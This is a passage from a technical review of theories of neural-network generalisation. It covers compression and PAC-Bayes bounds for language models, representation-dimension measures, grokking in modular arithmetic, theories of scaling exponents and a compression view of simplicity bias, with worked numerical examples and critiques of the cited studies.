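2. Consider one network, chosen in advance. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its test error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of independent training examples.
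3. Decide on a total probability of failure, Δ, and allow a network with a k-bit description a share of Δ·2^(−k). With a code of this kind, the shares add up to no more than Δ.
4. Set e^(−2nt²) equal to this share and solve for t.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every network in the code satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((k ln 2 + ln(1/Δ)) / 2n)

Because the bound holds for all the networks at once, it also holds for whichever one training produces.

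A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends this argument from single networks to probability distributions over networks. It replaces k ln 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a prior distribution, chosen before seeing the data, to the distribution that training produces. If the prior gives a network probability 2^(−k) and the trained distribution puts all its probability on that network, the divergence is again k ln 2.

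Suppose we train an image classifier on 50,000 examples. If it has a million weights and we store each in 32 bits, its description is 32 million bits long. With Δ = 0.05, the bound allows the test error rate to exceed the training error rate by 14.9. Such a bound is called vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1. Now suppose we restrict training to a 1,000-dimensional subspace, chosen in advance, and store each coordinate in 10 bits. The description shrinks to 10,000 bits, and the bound allows the test error rate to exceed the training error rate by only 0.26. If the network still fits the training data perfectly, we can guarantee that it classifies at least about three quarters of new images correctly.

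A network that has memorised random labels can't have a short description. Listing random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, so a network that can be described in 10,000 bits can't contain them. If such a network fits the real labels, it must be using regularities in the data.

### Bounds for language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, including models with nearly a billion parameters. The usual loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero, so they first mixed the model's prediction with a small amount of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 10 per cent guessing, for example, every token has a probability of at least 0.000002, which limits the loss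 to about 18.9 bits per token.

SubLoRA combines low-rank adaptation with training in a low-dimensional subspace, so that a model's description is short enough to give a meaningful generalisation bound. In the experiments, larger models were more compressible and had better bounds, which counts against the idea that each extra parameter adds a fixed amount of complexity.

But the method required such severe compression that the compressed models wrote poor text, and the bounds became vacuous for larger models. The method also treated each document as one example. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) treats each token as an example instead. For a fixed allowance, the permitted description length is proportional to the number of examples, n, so if documents average 1,000 tokens, a model's description can be about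 1,000 times as long. Milder compression, such as rounding the weights after training, is then enough. The paper reports non-vacuous bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and writes good text.

Tokens in a document aren't independent, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly. The 2024 paper instead uses martingales, which are random sequences whose expected next value, given everything so far, equals the current value. The difference between the loss on a token and its expected loss given the preceding text averages zero, so the running sum of these differences is a martingale. This kind of argument limits how much worse the model would do if we drew new next tokens after the same training contexts, which is a weaker guarantee than one for entirely new documents.

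*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) examines how such bounds change as models grow under compute-optimal training, in which developers choose the model size and number of training tokens that give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Its bound depends mainly on the number of parameters per training token, the variance of the loss from token to token, and the performance lost when the weights are rounded. The first stays roughly constant as models grow, so the bound improves because the other two fall.

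A non-vacuous bound can still be far above the true loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing has a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a bound of 12 bits would count as non-vacuous even for a model whose true loss was 3 bits. The model with the lower bound can also have the higher true loss. And if compressing a model changes its behaviour, the bound applies only to the compressed version.

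The larger limitation is that all these bounds start from the training loss, which we have to measure. If a language model sees each piece of text only once, its loss on each new batch, measured before the update, is a fair estimate of its loss on similar text. The gap between training and test loss, which the bounds limit, is then small anyway. The bounds don't explain why the training loss becomes so low, which is the harder question.

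### Early comparisons across many networks

Even if bounds are too loose to predict actual errors, some measure of complexity might still rank networks correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2020) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They varied common training settings and checked whether each measure rose and fell with the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training error. Many measures based on the size of the weights did poorly. Some based on sharpness, which is how fast the loss rises when the weights are disturbed, did better.

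Averages over many networks can hide failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a measure should work even in the setting where it does worst. If a measure explains generalisation, it should predict what happens when we change the learning rate, the width or the amount of data. Every measure in the study failed in some settings.

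The correlation between fractal dimension and generalisation can be misleading. The later part of a training path can be a jagged set of points in weight space, and fractal dimension describes how completely those points fill the space around them. Some theorists had derived bounds in which a lower dimension means better generalisation, and early experiments seemed to support them. *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2024) found that differences in training settings were partly responsible for the correlation. The learning rate, for instance, can affect both the dimension of the path and the test error, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. The dimension also failed to predict generalisation when networks started from poor initial weights.

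More recent studies usually measure the dimension of the activations instead, but they face the same problem.

### Embedding dimension

Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, argue that networks generalise better when their activations have a lower intrinsic dimension. Their bound contains a term proportional to

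n^(−1/d)

where d is the intrinsic dimension at some layer and n is the sample size. Halving this term takes 32 times as many examples if d is 5, and 1,024 times as many if d is 10. The term is multiplied by a second quantity, which measures how much the later layers can magnify small changes in the activations.

One study fine-tuned five residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and estimated the dimension of the final features separately for each class. Each class in each network gave one data point, for a total of 50 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100. Classes with a higher dimension tended to have a larger gap between test and training loss. But the points from one network aren't independent, and the comparison doesn't control for how difficult each class is. Images in a varied class could be both more spread out and harder to classify.

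The measurements may not reflect intrinsic dimension either. The estimator uses distances to nearest neighbours, and the correlation was stronger with more neighbours, up to several hundred of the 500 images in each CIFAR-10 class. With that many neighbours, the estimate mostly describes the overall spread of a class, which adds to the doubts Schulte and Rügamer raised about such estimators.

The theorem also can't explain the gap between training and test error that the experiments measure, because it treats the network as fixed and assumes that the n examples are independent of it. This is true of a validation set but not of the training set. For a validation set, Hoeffding's inequality already gives a better guarantee, which doesn't depend on dimension. With 10,000 examples, the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, with 95 per cent confidence.

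Yu and colleagues also report that lower dimension was associated with higher test accuracy across ten pretrained image models and twelve language models. They didn't control for model size, although the larger models were generally more accurate.

Yu and colleagues also manipulated the dimension directly, which is a stronger test. They trained six-layer fully connected networks and narrowed the third layer in steps from 100 neurons to 10. The dimension of its activations fell, but the generalisation gap did not steadily improve. An upper limit on the network's sensitivity rose at the same time, which they take as support for their two-part bound. The experiment shows at least that forcing a layer to have fewer dimensions does not reliably improve generalisation.

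### The sign of the correlation

*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) reports the opposite trend for image classifiers. In 52 networks trained on ImageNet, a higher participation ratio in the final features went with higher accuracy. When Yadav controlled for the number of parameters, the correlation was 0.67 with features measured on ImageNet images and 0.75 with features measured on CIFAR-10 images. Yadav didn't control for the training method or for the 13 families of architecture, which differ in much more than size.

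In eight text models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, the correlation had the opposite sign. The most accurate models had the lowest participation ratios, with a correlation of −0.96, or −0.90 after controlling for size. A network can separate two classes of review along a single direction, but it needs many directions to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The number of classes may therefore explain part of the reversal, but the study didn't vary it.

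Yadav also examined 15 language models that predict the next token, and reports a correlation of 0.69 between "compression" and the quality of the representation. The study used the participation ratio of the last layer as the measure of quality, and did not measure these models' accuracy. Compression is the logarithm of that same participation ratio divided by the first layer's, so the two would probably be correlated even if neither were related to performance.

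Two interventions were meant to show that dimension affects accuracy. In the first, Yadav added noise to the final features of three networks trained on CIFAR-10. The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, rose as accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.94. But noise also damages the features, so we can't tell whether the damage or the higher dimension caused the errors. The size of the effect also varied widely between networks. In one residual network, the participation ratio rose from 9.8 to 229 and accuracy fell by only 1.5 percentage points, while a network with a different architecture lost 76 points.

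The second intervention is more informative. Yadav kept only the top principal components of the final features and discarded the rest.

| Components kept, out of 512 | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 48 | −0.03 |
| 16 | −0.02 |
| 9 | −0.05 |
| 8 | −3.02 |
| 7 | −5.18 |

Accuracy barely changed until fewer than nine components remained. Neural collapse predicts nine directions for ten classes, so theory gives the right number in advance. But it would give the same number for a network that classified new images badly, so we can't use the number of directions a classifier needs to predict how often it will be right.

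### A bottleneck in a recurrent network

Removing a low-dimensional layer is a more drastic intervention. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained recurrent networks to predict the next step of a moving point. The point followed one of six three-dimensional systems of equations, such as the chaotic Lorenz system. They randomly rotated its path into a ten-dimensional space and added noise. They trained the networks on three of the systems, then tested them on new rotations of those three and on the other three systems.

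The network had 500 recurrent neurons with fixed random connections, followed by a narrow bottleneck layer and a linear readout. It succeeded on both new rotations and new systems with the bottleneck, but failed on both without it, despite fitting the training data. Rajpal and Goodman take this as evidence that generalising in this task requires a low-dimensional representation.

However, the best bottleneck width was ten, the dimension of the input, rather than three, the dimension of the underlying motion. This makes sense because each rotation puts the three-dimensional path in a different part of the input space, and the same fixed readout has to work for all of them. Activity in the bottleneck still varied mainly along three dimensions.

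A bottleneck of width ten doesn't restrict what this network can compute, because the bottleneck and the readout are both linear and together amount to one matrix that turns 500 numbers into ten. Such a matrix has rank at most ten even without a bottleneck. The benefit must therefore come from the way the network is trained. Gradient descent trains the bottleneck, whereas in the network without one, only the readout is trained, by ridge regression. A fairer comparison would replace the bottleneck with a trained layer of 500 neurons. If that network also generalised, the advantage would come from learning features rather than from the small number of dimensions.

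### Dimension as a warning

Researchers have so far compared most of these measures with errors they could have measured directly on a test set. A measure would be more useful if it could warn of failures on data we don't have yet. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, by Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, looks for such warnings in networks trained on CIFAR-10.

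The researchers varied the learning rate, weight decay and random seed for each architecture and optimiser. All networks classified over 99 per cent of the training images and between 88 and 95 per cent of the test images correctly. They then froze each network's features and trained a new linear classifier on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. They compared this classifier's accuracy with the effective dimension of the original classes, a measure that gives most weight to the directions that matter for separating the classes with a flat boundary.

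Networks whose classes had a lower effective dimension did worse on the new task. Across five architectures, the correlation between effective dimension and accuracy on the new task ranged from 0.68 to 0.95. Accuracy on the original data predicted it less well in all five. Comparing networks with the same architecture removes one important source of confounding, but the experiments varied the training settings rather than the dimension itself. Strong weight decay, for example, might reduce the dimension and harm transfer for separate reasons.

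Another test used 20 architectures from a public library that provides two sets of weights for each, the newer of which always has higher accuracy on ImageNet. The task was to choose the set that would do better on each of nine other datasets. Choosing by the geometric measures was correct 73 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

This comparison makes the geometric measures look better than they are, because the 37 per cent baseline is worse than chance. Always choosing the older weights would have been correct about 63 per cent of the time, and the geometric measures improve on that by only about ten percentage points. The two sets of weights also come from different training methods, so the measures may partly be detecting the method.

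### Does neural collapse track test error?

Chou and colleagues also found that networks closer to neural collapse mostly transferred worse. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran similarly found in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* that training for longer can make a network's final features less useful for another task.

A network can become less useful for other tasks as it becomes better adapted to its original one. For example, if a network trained to distinguish animals from vehicles collapses completely, every animal has the same final features, so no classifier that uses those features can distinguish a cat from a dog.

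Hui and colleagues separate collapse on the training set from collapse on new examples when considering test error on the original task. Collapse often occurs on the training set but not on the test set, so they regard it mainly as a fact about optimisation. If every new image's features landed exactly on the correct class mean, the network would make no errors. Explaining complete collapse on new examples is therefore no easier than explaining perfect accuracy.

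The evidence from language models is somewhat more favourable. *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) found that the signs of collapse that strengthen with model size are linked to better performance on new text, and found some evidence of a link that doesn't depend on size. But moderate clustering by next token may help a model that still keeps most of the differences between contexts, and the results on image classifiers show that clustering can become excessive.

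### Measuring structure and predicting it

A theory could predict test error from structure measured in a trained network, or it could predict the structure as well. The correlation studies attempt only the first, and a test set is a simpler and more accurate way to estimate ordinary test error. Compression bounds can be computed without a test set, but only after training, because nobody knows in advance how well the network will compress.

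The kernel formula comes closest to predicting both, because a lazy network's kernel is fixed before training. The calculation still needs the kernel's eigenfunctions and the target's coefficients. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) notes that the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues are known only in the simplest cases, so researchers have to estimate them numerically for real images.

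In a rich network, the representation itself depends on training. For example, when Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network on 14 of 49 pairings, the choice between SGD and simplified Muon affected both the rank of the hidden layer and whether the network generalised. If we measured both hidden layers, a readout theory might explain why the SGD network did better. But we would also need a theory of how the optimiser shapes the hidden layer to predict it before training.

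## Has any theory predicted a result before the experiment?

A few theories have predicted a result before the experiment, mostly for small networks and usually without predicting an exact number. This section covers networks that suddenly learn modular arithmetic, and the rate at which a language model's loss falls as the model grows.

Each claim could be a prediction, a fit or an explanation after the fact, and the difference matters. A prediction can be derived without using the result it predicts. A fit has at least one number adjusted to match the result, and an explanation after the fact accounts for something researchers already knew. Researchers usually publish a derivation together with its test, so outsiders can rarely confirm which came first, but they can check whether the calculation used the result.

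### Addition on a circle

In 2022, Power and colleagues reported grokking in small transformers trained on arithmetic puzzles. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned. It receives two numbers, a and b, from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted these, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it rose to nearly 100 per cent.

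The network adds by rotation. It turns each number into an angle, combines the angles of a and b, and gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

where P is 113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The score is highest when c is the correct remainder, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. The network never has to add a and b directly, since products of their sines and cosines give the sine and cosine of the combined angle.

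When P = 7, the sum 5 + 4 leaves remainder 2. For k = 1, the angles for 5 and 4 are 257° and 206°. They add up to 463°, and subtracting a full turn of 360° leaves 103°, which is the angle for 2.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

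Using two frequencies instead of one widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones. This matters more for larger P. With P = 113 and one frequency, the best wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), each with a sine and a cosine, so its output depends on ten directions in the space of its 512 neurons. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

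This description of low-dimensional structure is about as complete as any given for a trained network, and it came from inspecting the network rather than from theory. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the wave-based circuit grew gradually between about passes 1,400 and 9,400, before test accuracy jumped. To track its growth, they had to know the five frequencies, which they read off the finished network. They acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come.

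### How many examples determine the rule?

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, calculated a critical training-set size for ordinary (non-modular) addition. Their model gives each number i a trainable vector Eᵢ, adds the vectors for the two numbers, and passes the sum to a decoder network trained to produce the answer.

Suppose 6 + 8 and 5 + 9 are both in the training set. If the decoder fits the data and never gives the same output for different inputs, then the vectors for these numbers must satisfy E₆ + E₈ = E₅ + E₉. Each pair of training examples with the same sum gives a linear equation like this one. With enough equations, the only solution places the vectors at equal steps along a straight line, and the network then gets unseen sums right too.

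We can roughly check the threshold by counting. The numbers 0 to 9 have ten unknown positions along each coordinate. The equations can't fix the origin or the step length, so we need eight independent equations. A random 22 of the 55 different sums cover about 14 different totals on average. Each additional sum with a total already covered gives one equation, so 22 sums give about eight.

Twenty-two is 40 per cent of 55, and Liu and colleagues' full calculation also puts the threshold near 40 per cent. The networks they trained began to find the straight line at about that fraction. The calculation counts as a prediction because it needs only the list of training pairs. Power and colleagues had already found that small training sets delay generalisation, so the new result was the location of the threshold. The theory also predicts the time to generalisation, but only the trend matched experiment.

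For modular addition in a transformer, the explanation came after the experiment. The vectors representing the numbers formed a circle when the network generalised. Their effective dimension rose until that point and then dropped sharply.

### Unlearning a rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, derived a more surprising prediction from a cruder theory. They assume that a network can fit the training data with either of two circuits, one that memorises the answers and one that applies the rule. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, the one that needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers. Grokking happens when the circuit that applies the rule is more efficient but slower to learn.

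The rule needs the same weights however many examples there are, while memorising needs larger weights for each extra example. Suppose the rule costs 1,000 units of squared weight and memorising costs one unit per example. Memorising is then cheaper below 1,000 examples, and the rule is cheaper above. Stronger weight decay multiplies both costs equally, so the crossing point doesn't move. (Singular learning theory has a similar switch between solutions as data accumulate.)

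Varma and colleagues predicted that a network which has already grokked should lose the rule if it continues training on a small enough subset of its data. They call this ungrokking. Ordinary forgetting usually involves training on something new, but here the network already answers every remaining example correctly. They also predicted that accuracy would fall sharply as the subset shrinks past a certain size, and that this size would not depend on the strength of weight decay.

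The experiments matched all of these predictions. On addition modulo 113, final test accuracy fell from high to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes, and the curves for different strengths of weight decay almost coincided. The same pattern appeared on other tasks.

Ungrokking also distinguishes the circuit-efficiency account from that of Liu and colleagues. In their simplified dynamics, a network whose vectors already lie on a line satisfies every equation, so removing examples does not change the vectors. Ungrokking requires a force that pushes the network away from the rule, and in the circuit-efficiency account that force is weight decay.

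I think ungrokking is the clearest advance prediction in work on grokking, but it is qualitative. The theory implies that a critical dataset size exists, but the size itself had to be estimated from experiments. Semi-grokking is a weaker example. The theory allowed, but did not require, that a network near the critical size could settle on a mixture of both circuits and reach middling accuracy. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly showed this.

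The main difficulty for the theory is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias, which may be true but wasn't part of the theory they tested. They also don't explain why the rule takes longer to learn.

### Why waves?

Neither account explains why the network uses sines and cosines. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives them by maximising the margin. The margin is the score of the right answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer, on the example where this difference is smallest. With cross-entropy loss and a very weak penalty on the weights, the best solution approaches the largest margin possible for weights of a given total size.

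"Feature emergence via margin maximization: case studies in algebraic tasks" proves that for modular addition, every neuron in a maximum-margin network responds to a single frequency. Other weights can fit all the data, but with a smaller margin. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer, a squaring activation function, an unusual penalty on the weights and at least 4(P − 1) neurons, where P is the modulus. For P = 113, that is 448 neurons.

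The theorem explains the waves after Nanda and colleagues had already found them. It also implies that the network uses every frequency, which we can check. Their transformer used only five of the 56 frequencies possible for P = 113. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises earlier findings that networks with one hidden layer and no attention use all the frequencies, while transformers use far fewer. So the theorem is right about the type of network it describes, but its count doesn't apply to the transformer that prompted it.

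The proof also assumes that the training set contains every possible pair. That leaves no unseen inputs, so the theorem can't predict how many examples a network needs before it generalises.

The theory is useful for choosing what to measure. For multiplication modulo a prime, researchers had found a dense set of frequencies and concluded that the network used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they had used the wrong coordinates. For example, modulo 7, the non-zero numbers are the powers of 3, and multiplying two of them means adding their exponents. If we order the numbers by exponent, the frequencies become sparse again. Morwani and colleagues' version of the theorem for general groups had suggested coordinates of this kind three years earlier.

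*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses how two-layer networks learn features during training. In this account, the output layer first fits the data using random hidden features. The gradient it sends back then lets each hidden neuron climb an energy function whose peaks are the features that can emerge. For addition among M numbers, the number of examples needed to keep the useful peaks grows roughly as M log M, while the number of possible pairs grows as M². Going from 50 numbers to 100 should therefore cut the fraction of pairs needed by about 40 per cent. The theory predicts the growth rate, but the constant in front still has to be measured. Alternating gradient flows, described earlier, address the related question of the order in which the frequencies appear.

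### Training paths with few directions

In two recent preprints, Yongzhong Xu looks for low-dimensional structure in the path the weights take during training instead. For *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), Xu trained transformers with about 290,000 parameters on six operations modulo 97, and the models grokked on four of them. A single principal component accounted for 68 to 83 per cent of the variance in the path of the attention weights.

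That is less striking than it sounds, because the first principal component of a long random walk already holds about 61 per cent of the variance. Xu found the paths 5 to 20 standard deviations more concentrated than random walks, but runs without weight decay, which generally don't grok, also had fairly concentrated paths.

Xu also measured how far apart the weights end up when the network trains on two small batches of data in opposite orders, which is a sign of curvature in the loss. In all 12 grokking runs at the main settings, this measure began to climb 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. It also climbed in runs that never generalised. By the end, it had increased at least 513-fold in the runs that grokked and at most 47-fold in those that didn't, but early in training the two groups overlapped. Xu accepts that the measure can't predict which runs will grok.

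Xu's interventions are more informative. When Xu confined the gradient to 16 leading directions of the training path, none of 12 runs grokked. Confining it to 16 random directions also stopped grokking, so full confinement is little evidence that the leading directions are special. Partial confinement delayed grokking only when it used the leading directions. As in Song and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, small movements outside the leading directions seem to be essential.

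In the companion preprint, *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, Xu trained networks on three operations at once. Two to six directions of the training path were enough to rebuild a network with 95 per cent of the original accuracy. Compressing each weight matrix separately worked much worse: at rank 64, accuracy ranged from 3 to 87 per cent.

However, Xu took the directions from checkpoints of the same run, so nobody could have used the reconstruction to forecast that run. It describes the finished run compactly, but even for a random walk, the five leading directions would contain about 96 per cent of the squared distance from start to finish.

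### From arithmetic to language

Modular addition is unusually easy to analyse because it has an exact rule, a finite list of inputs and a symmetry that the proofs rely on. Varma and colleagues point out that their explanation also requires two distinct kinds of circuit, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits at once, such as those for spelling, grammar and facts, and these probably vary widely in how quickly they are learned and how efficient they are. No single circuit fits the training data by itself, so it isn't clear how to define a circuit's efficiency.

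The delay also depends on the set-up. Liu and colleagues made it disappear from a transformer by adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They produced it on handwritten digits with only 1,000 images and unusually large starting weights. A language model trained on most of its text only once has little chance to memorise everything long before it generalises. Its individual skills might still appear suddenly, but a theory of grokking would need a way to identify those skills before it could predict when they will appear.

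For language models, theorists have had more success with the total loss, which falls smoothly.

### The exponent to be explained

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls roughly as N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. This scaling exponent of 0.076 means that ten times as many parameters reduce the loss by about 16 per cent.

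But the exponent depends on the curve one fits. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) allowed for a part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest fell with an exponent of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The two results are less contradictory than they look. In the paper's formula, a model with a billion parameters and unlimited data has a removable loss of about 0.35 out of a total of 2.04, so the total falls with a local exponent of only 0.34 × 0.35/2.04, or about 0.06.

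A theory of scaling has to specify which of these exponents it means.

### Covering a manifold

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) start from the manifold hypothesis and assume that the data lie on a d-dimensional surface. They also assume that a network with N parameters divides this surface into about N patches and uses a linear function on each.

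1. Each patch has width of about N^(−1/d), because N patches must fill d dimensions.
2. A linear function misses the curvature of the target, so its error is proportional to the width squared.
3. The squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the width, which is N^(−4/d).

Cross-entropy behaves much like squared error when the predicted probabilities are nearly right, so the exponent should again be about 4/d. When d is large, adding parameters barely narrows the patches, so the loss falls slowly.

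Sharma and Kaplan tested their formula, exponent = 4/d, on data generated by other networks, where they could vary the dimension d. It worked well, which counts as a prediction. For language, an exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53. Their estimates from a language model's activations were higher, which doesn't support the equality but is compatible with their weaker claim that the exponent is at least 4/d.

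I don't think the comparison can settle much, because both dimensions are uncertain. If the exponent is 0.34, the implied dimension is about 12 instead of 53. The measured dimension is no more certain, given Schulte and Rügamer's evidence that the usual estimators don't track intrinsic dimension in language models. Inferring the dimension from the exponent is a fit, and it tests the theory only if someone can measure the dimension independently.

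### Overlapping features and separate skills

In their work on superposition, Liu, Liu and Gore instead attribute the power law to interference between overlapping features. The squared overlap of two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so the loss from interference should halve when the width m doubles. This holds for a wide range of feature frequencies, and the open language models they examined came close to this scaling.

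If depth grows in proportion to width m, the parameter count N grows roughly as m³ and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent is then about 0.33, very close to the parameter exponent of 0.34. The toy model predicts the dependence on width, but the agreement with the parameter exponent relies on the assumption about depth. In the toy model, the loss also comes from limited width, whereas real models gain from depth too.

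Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that language consists of separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. If the k-th most common skill is needed with frequency k^(−(1+α)), a model that has learned the first n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α). The total loss falls smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly.

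If the number of skills a model learns, n, grows in proportion to N, the parameter exponent is α. This α has to be fitted to the observed exponent, because nobody has a reliable list of skills and their frequencies, though the researchers grouped tokens by their gradients and found tentative support for a suitable power law. The relation between the parameter and data exponents is easier to test. If a model must see a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, then n grows as D^(1/(1+α)), where D is the amount of data, so the data exponent is α/(1 + α). A parameter exponent of 0.34 gives a data exponent of 0.25, which is fairly close to the observed 0.28. Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 gives 0.071, which is a poor match for their observed 0.095.

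### Exponents from text statistics

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (Cagnetta et al., 2026) has perhaps the best claim to a real prediction for language models. It calculates the data exponent from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the correlation between tokens weakens with the distance t between them, which the paper describes as t^(−β). The second is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. With t tokens of context, the remaining avoidable uncertainty is proportional to t^(−γ).

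With D training tokens, random noise in a measured correlation is about D^(−1/2). The model can therefore detect a dependence at distance t only if t^(−β) exceeds this noise, so its useful context grows as D^(1/(2β)). The avoidable loss then falls as

D^(−γ/(2β))

For example, if β is 1 and γ is 0.3, the exponent is 0.15. The formula has no constant fitted to the scaling curve. Cagnetta and colleagues report that it closely matched the exponents of GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style models trained from scratch on a collection of simple stories and on Wikipedia articles.

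In practice, estimating γ requires a trained language model, because long contexts repeat too rarely for us to find their uncertainty by counting. The formula can still predict how another model will scale on the same text, but its inputs aren't completely independent of training. It also applies only when data, rather than model size, limits performance.

In *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws*, Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict random walks on random graphs, in which each step depends only on the current position. The loss followed power laws even when the data contained no power-law correlations, which challenges the common assumption that power laws in the loss must come from power laws in the data. The exponents changed steadily when the team trained models on text from progressively simpler language models.

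This makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot poor evidence for any particular mechanism, and a single matching exponent is poor evidence too. The formula from Cagnetta and colleagues might still be correct for natural text, even if other mechanisms produce power laws elsewhere. A stronger test would be to change the text so that β or γ shifts by a known amount, and publish the predicted exponent before training the models.

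## Can theory predict behaviour that the training data leave open?

Scaling laws can predict a model's loss, but models with the same loss can behave differently on new inputs, as the two-weight example showed. Suppose we train a classifier on pictures of red squares, labelled A, and blue circles, labelled B. At least four rules fit these data perfectly.

| Answer A if the object is | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Red circle |
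|---|---|---|---|---|
| square | A | B | A | B |
| red | A | B | B | A |
| square or red | A | B | A | A |
| both square and red | A | B | B | B |

We couldn't find out which rule the network has learned by training or testing it on more red squares and blue circles. This problem is called underdetermination, or underspecification. The training data don't determine the network's answer for a blue square, so that answer must also depend on its architecture, starting weights or optimiser. A theory that covers these might predict the answer.

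### The cheapest description

One candidate theory is that networks choose the rule that gives the shortest description of the training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, make this precise with a two-part code. Imagine sending the labels of N training examples to someone who already has the inputs. The first part of the message describes a rule, and the second uses the rule's predictions to encode the labels. The expected length is

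L + N·c

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and c is the average number of bits per label. A rule that is always right, and certain of its answers, has c = 0. With two equally common labels, a rule that is right 75 per cent of the time, and gives its answers that probability, has c = 0.81.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured images of handwritten digits. The network had to decide whether each digit was 5 or more, and could use up to three clues. The digit's shape predicts the label reliably. Its colour also predicts the label, but the relationship reverses between two groups of images. A watermark in the last column of pixels shows which group an image belongs to, so colour and watermark together determine the label exactly. But the network has to memorise many arbitrary patterns to use the watermark.

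Suppose colour alone gives the right label 75 per cent of the time and shape 85 per cent. Suppose also the rules for colour, shape, and colour with watermark take 20, 400 and 8,000 bits to describe. The total lengths in bits are then as follows.

| Rule | 500 examples | 5,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 426 | 4,076 | 40,584 |
| Shape | 705 | 3,449 | 30,892 |
| Colour and watermark | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

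The shortest description uses colour at first, shape after about 1,900 examples, and the watermark after about 12,500. If only shape is reliable outside the training data, collecting more examples would first improve generalisation and then worsen it. The free-energy formula in singular learning theory has a similar trade-off, although its penalty for complexity grows with the logarithm of the number of examples.

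In the example of squares and circles, all four rules have c = 0. The theory therefore predicts that the network learns the rule with the smallest L, however many examples we collect. To use this prediction, we have to know which rule is simplest for the network.

To measure L for one clue, Marty and colleagues shuffle the others so that only that clue is informative, then train networks on larger and larger samples. L is the total extra loss on new examples before the network has learned the clue fully. By this measure, a rule is simple if the network can learn it from few examples.

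They then trained networks on the original images, with all the clues intact. Across many versions of the task, they compared the sample size at which the theory predicted networks would switch between clues with the size at which they did. The correlation was 0.976, and the predicted sizes were close to the real ones. The networks switched gradually, probably because they can combine clues, whereas the theory allows for only one rule at a time.

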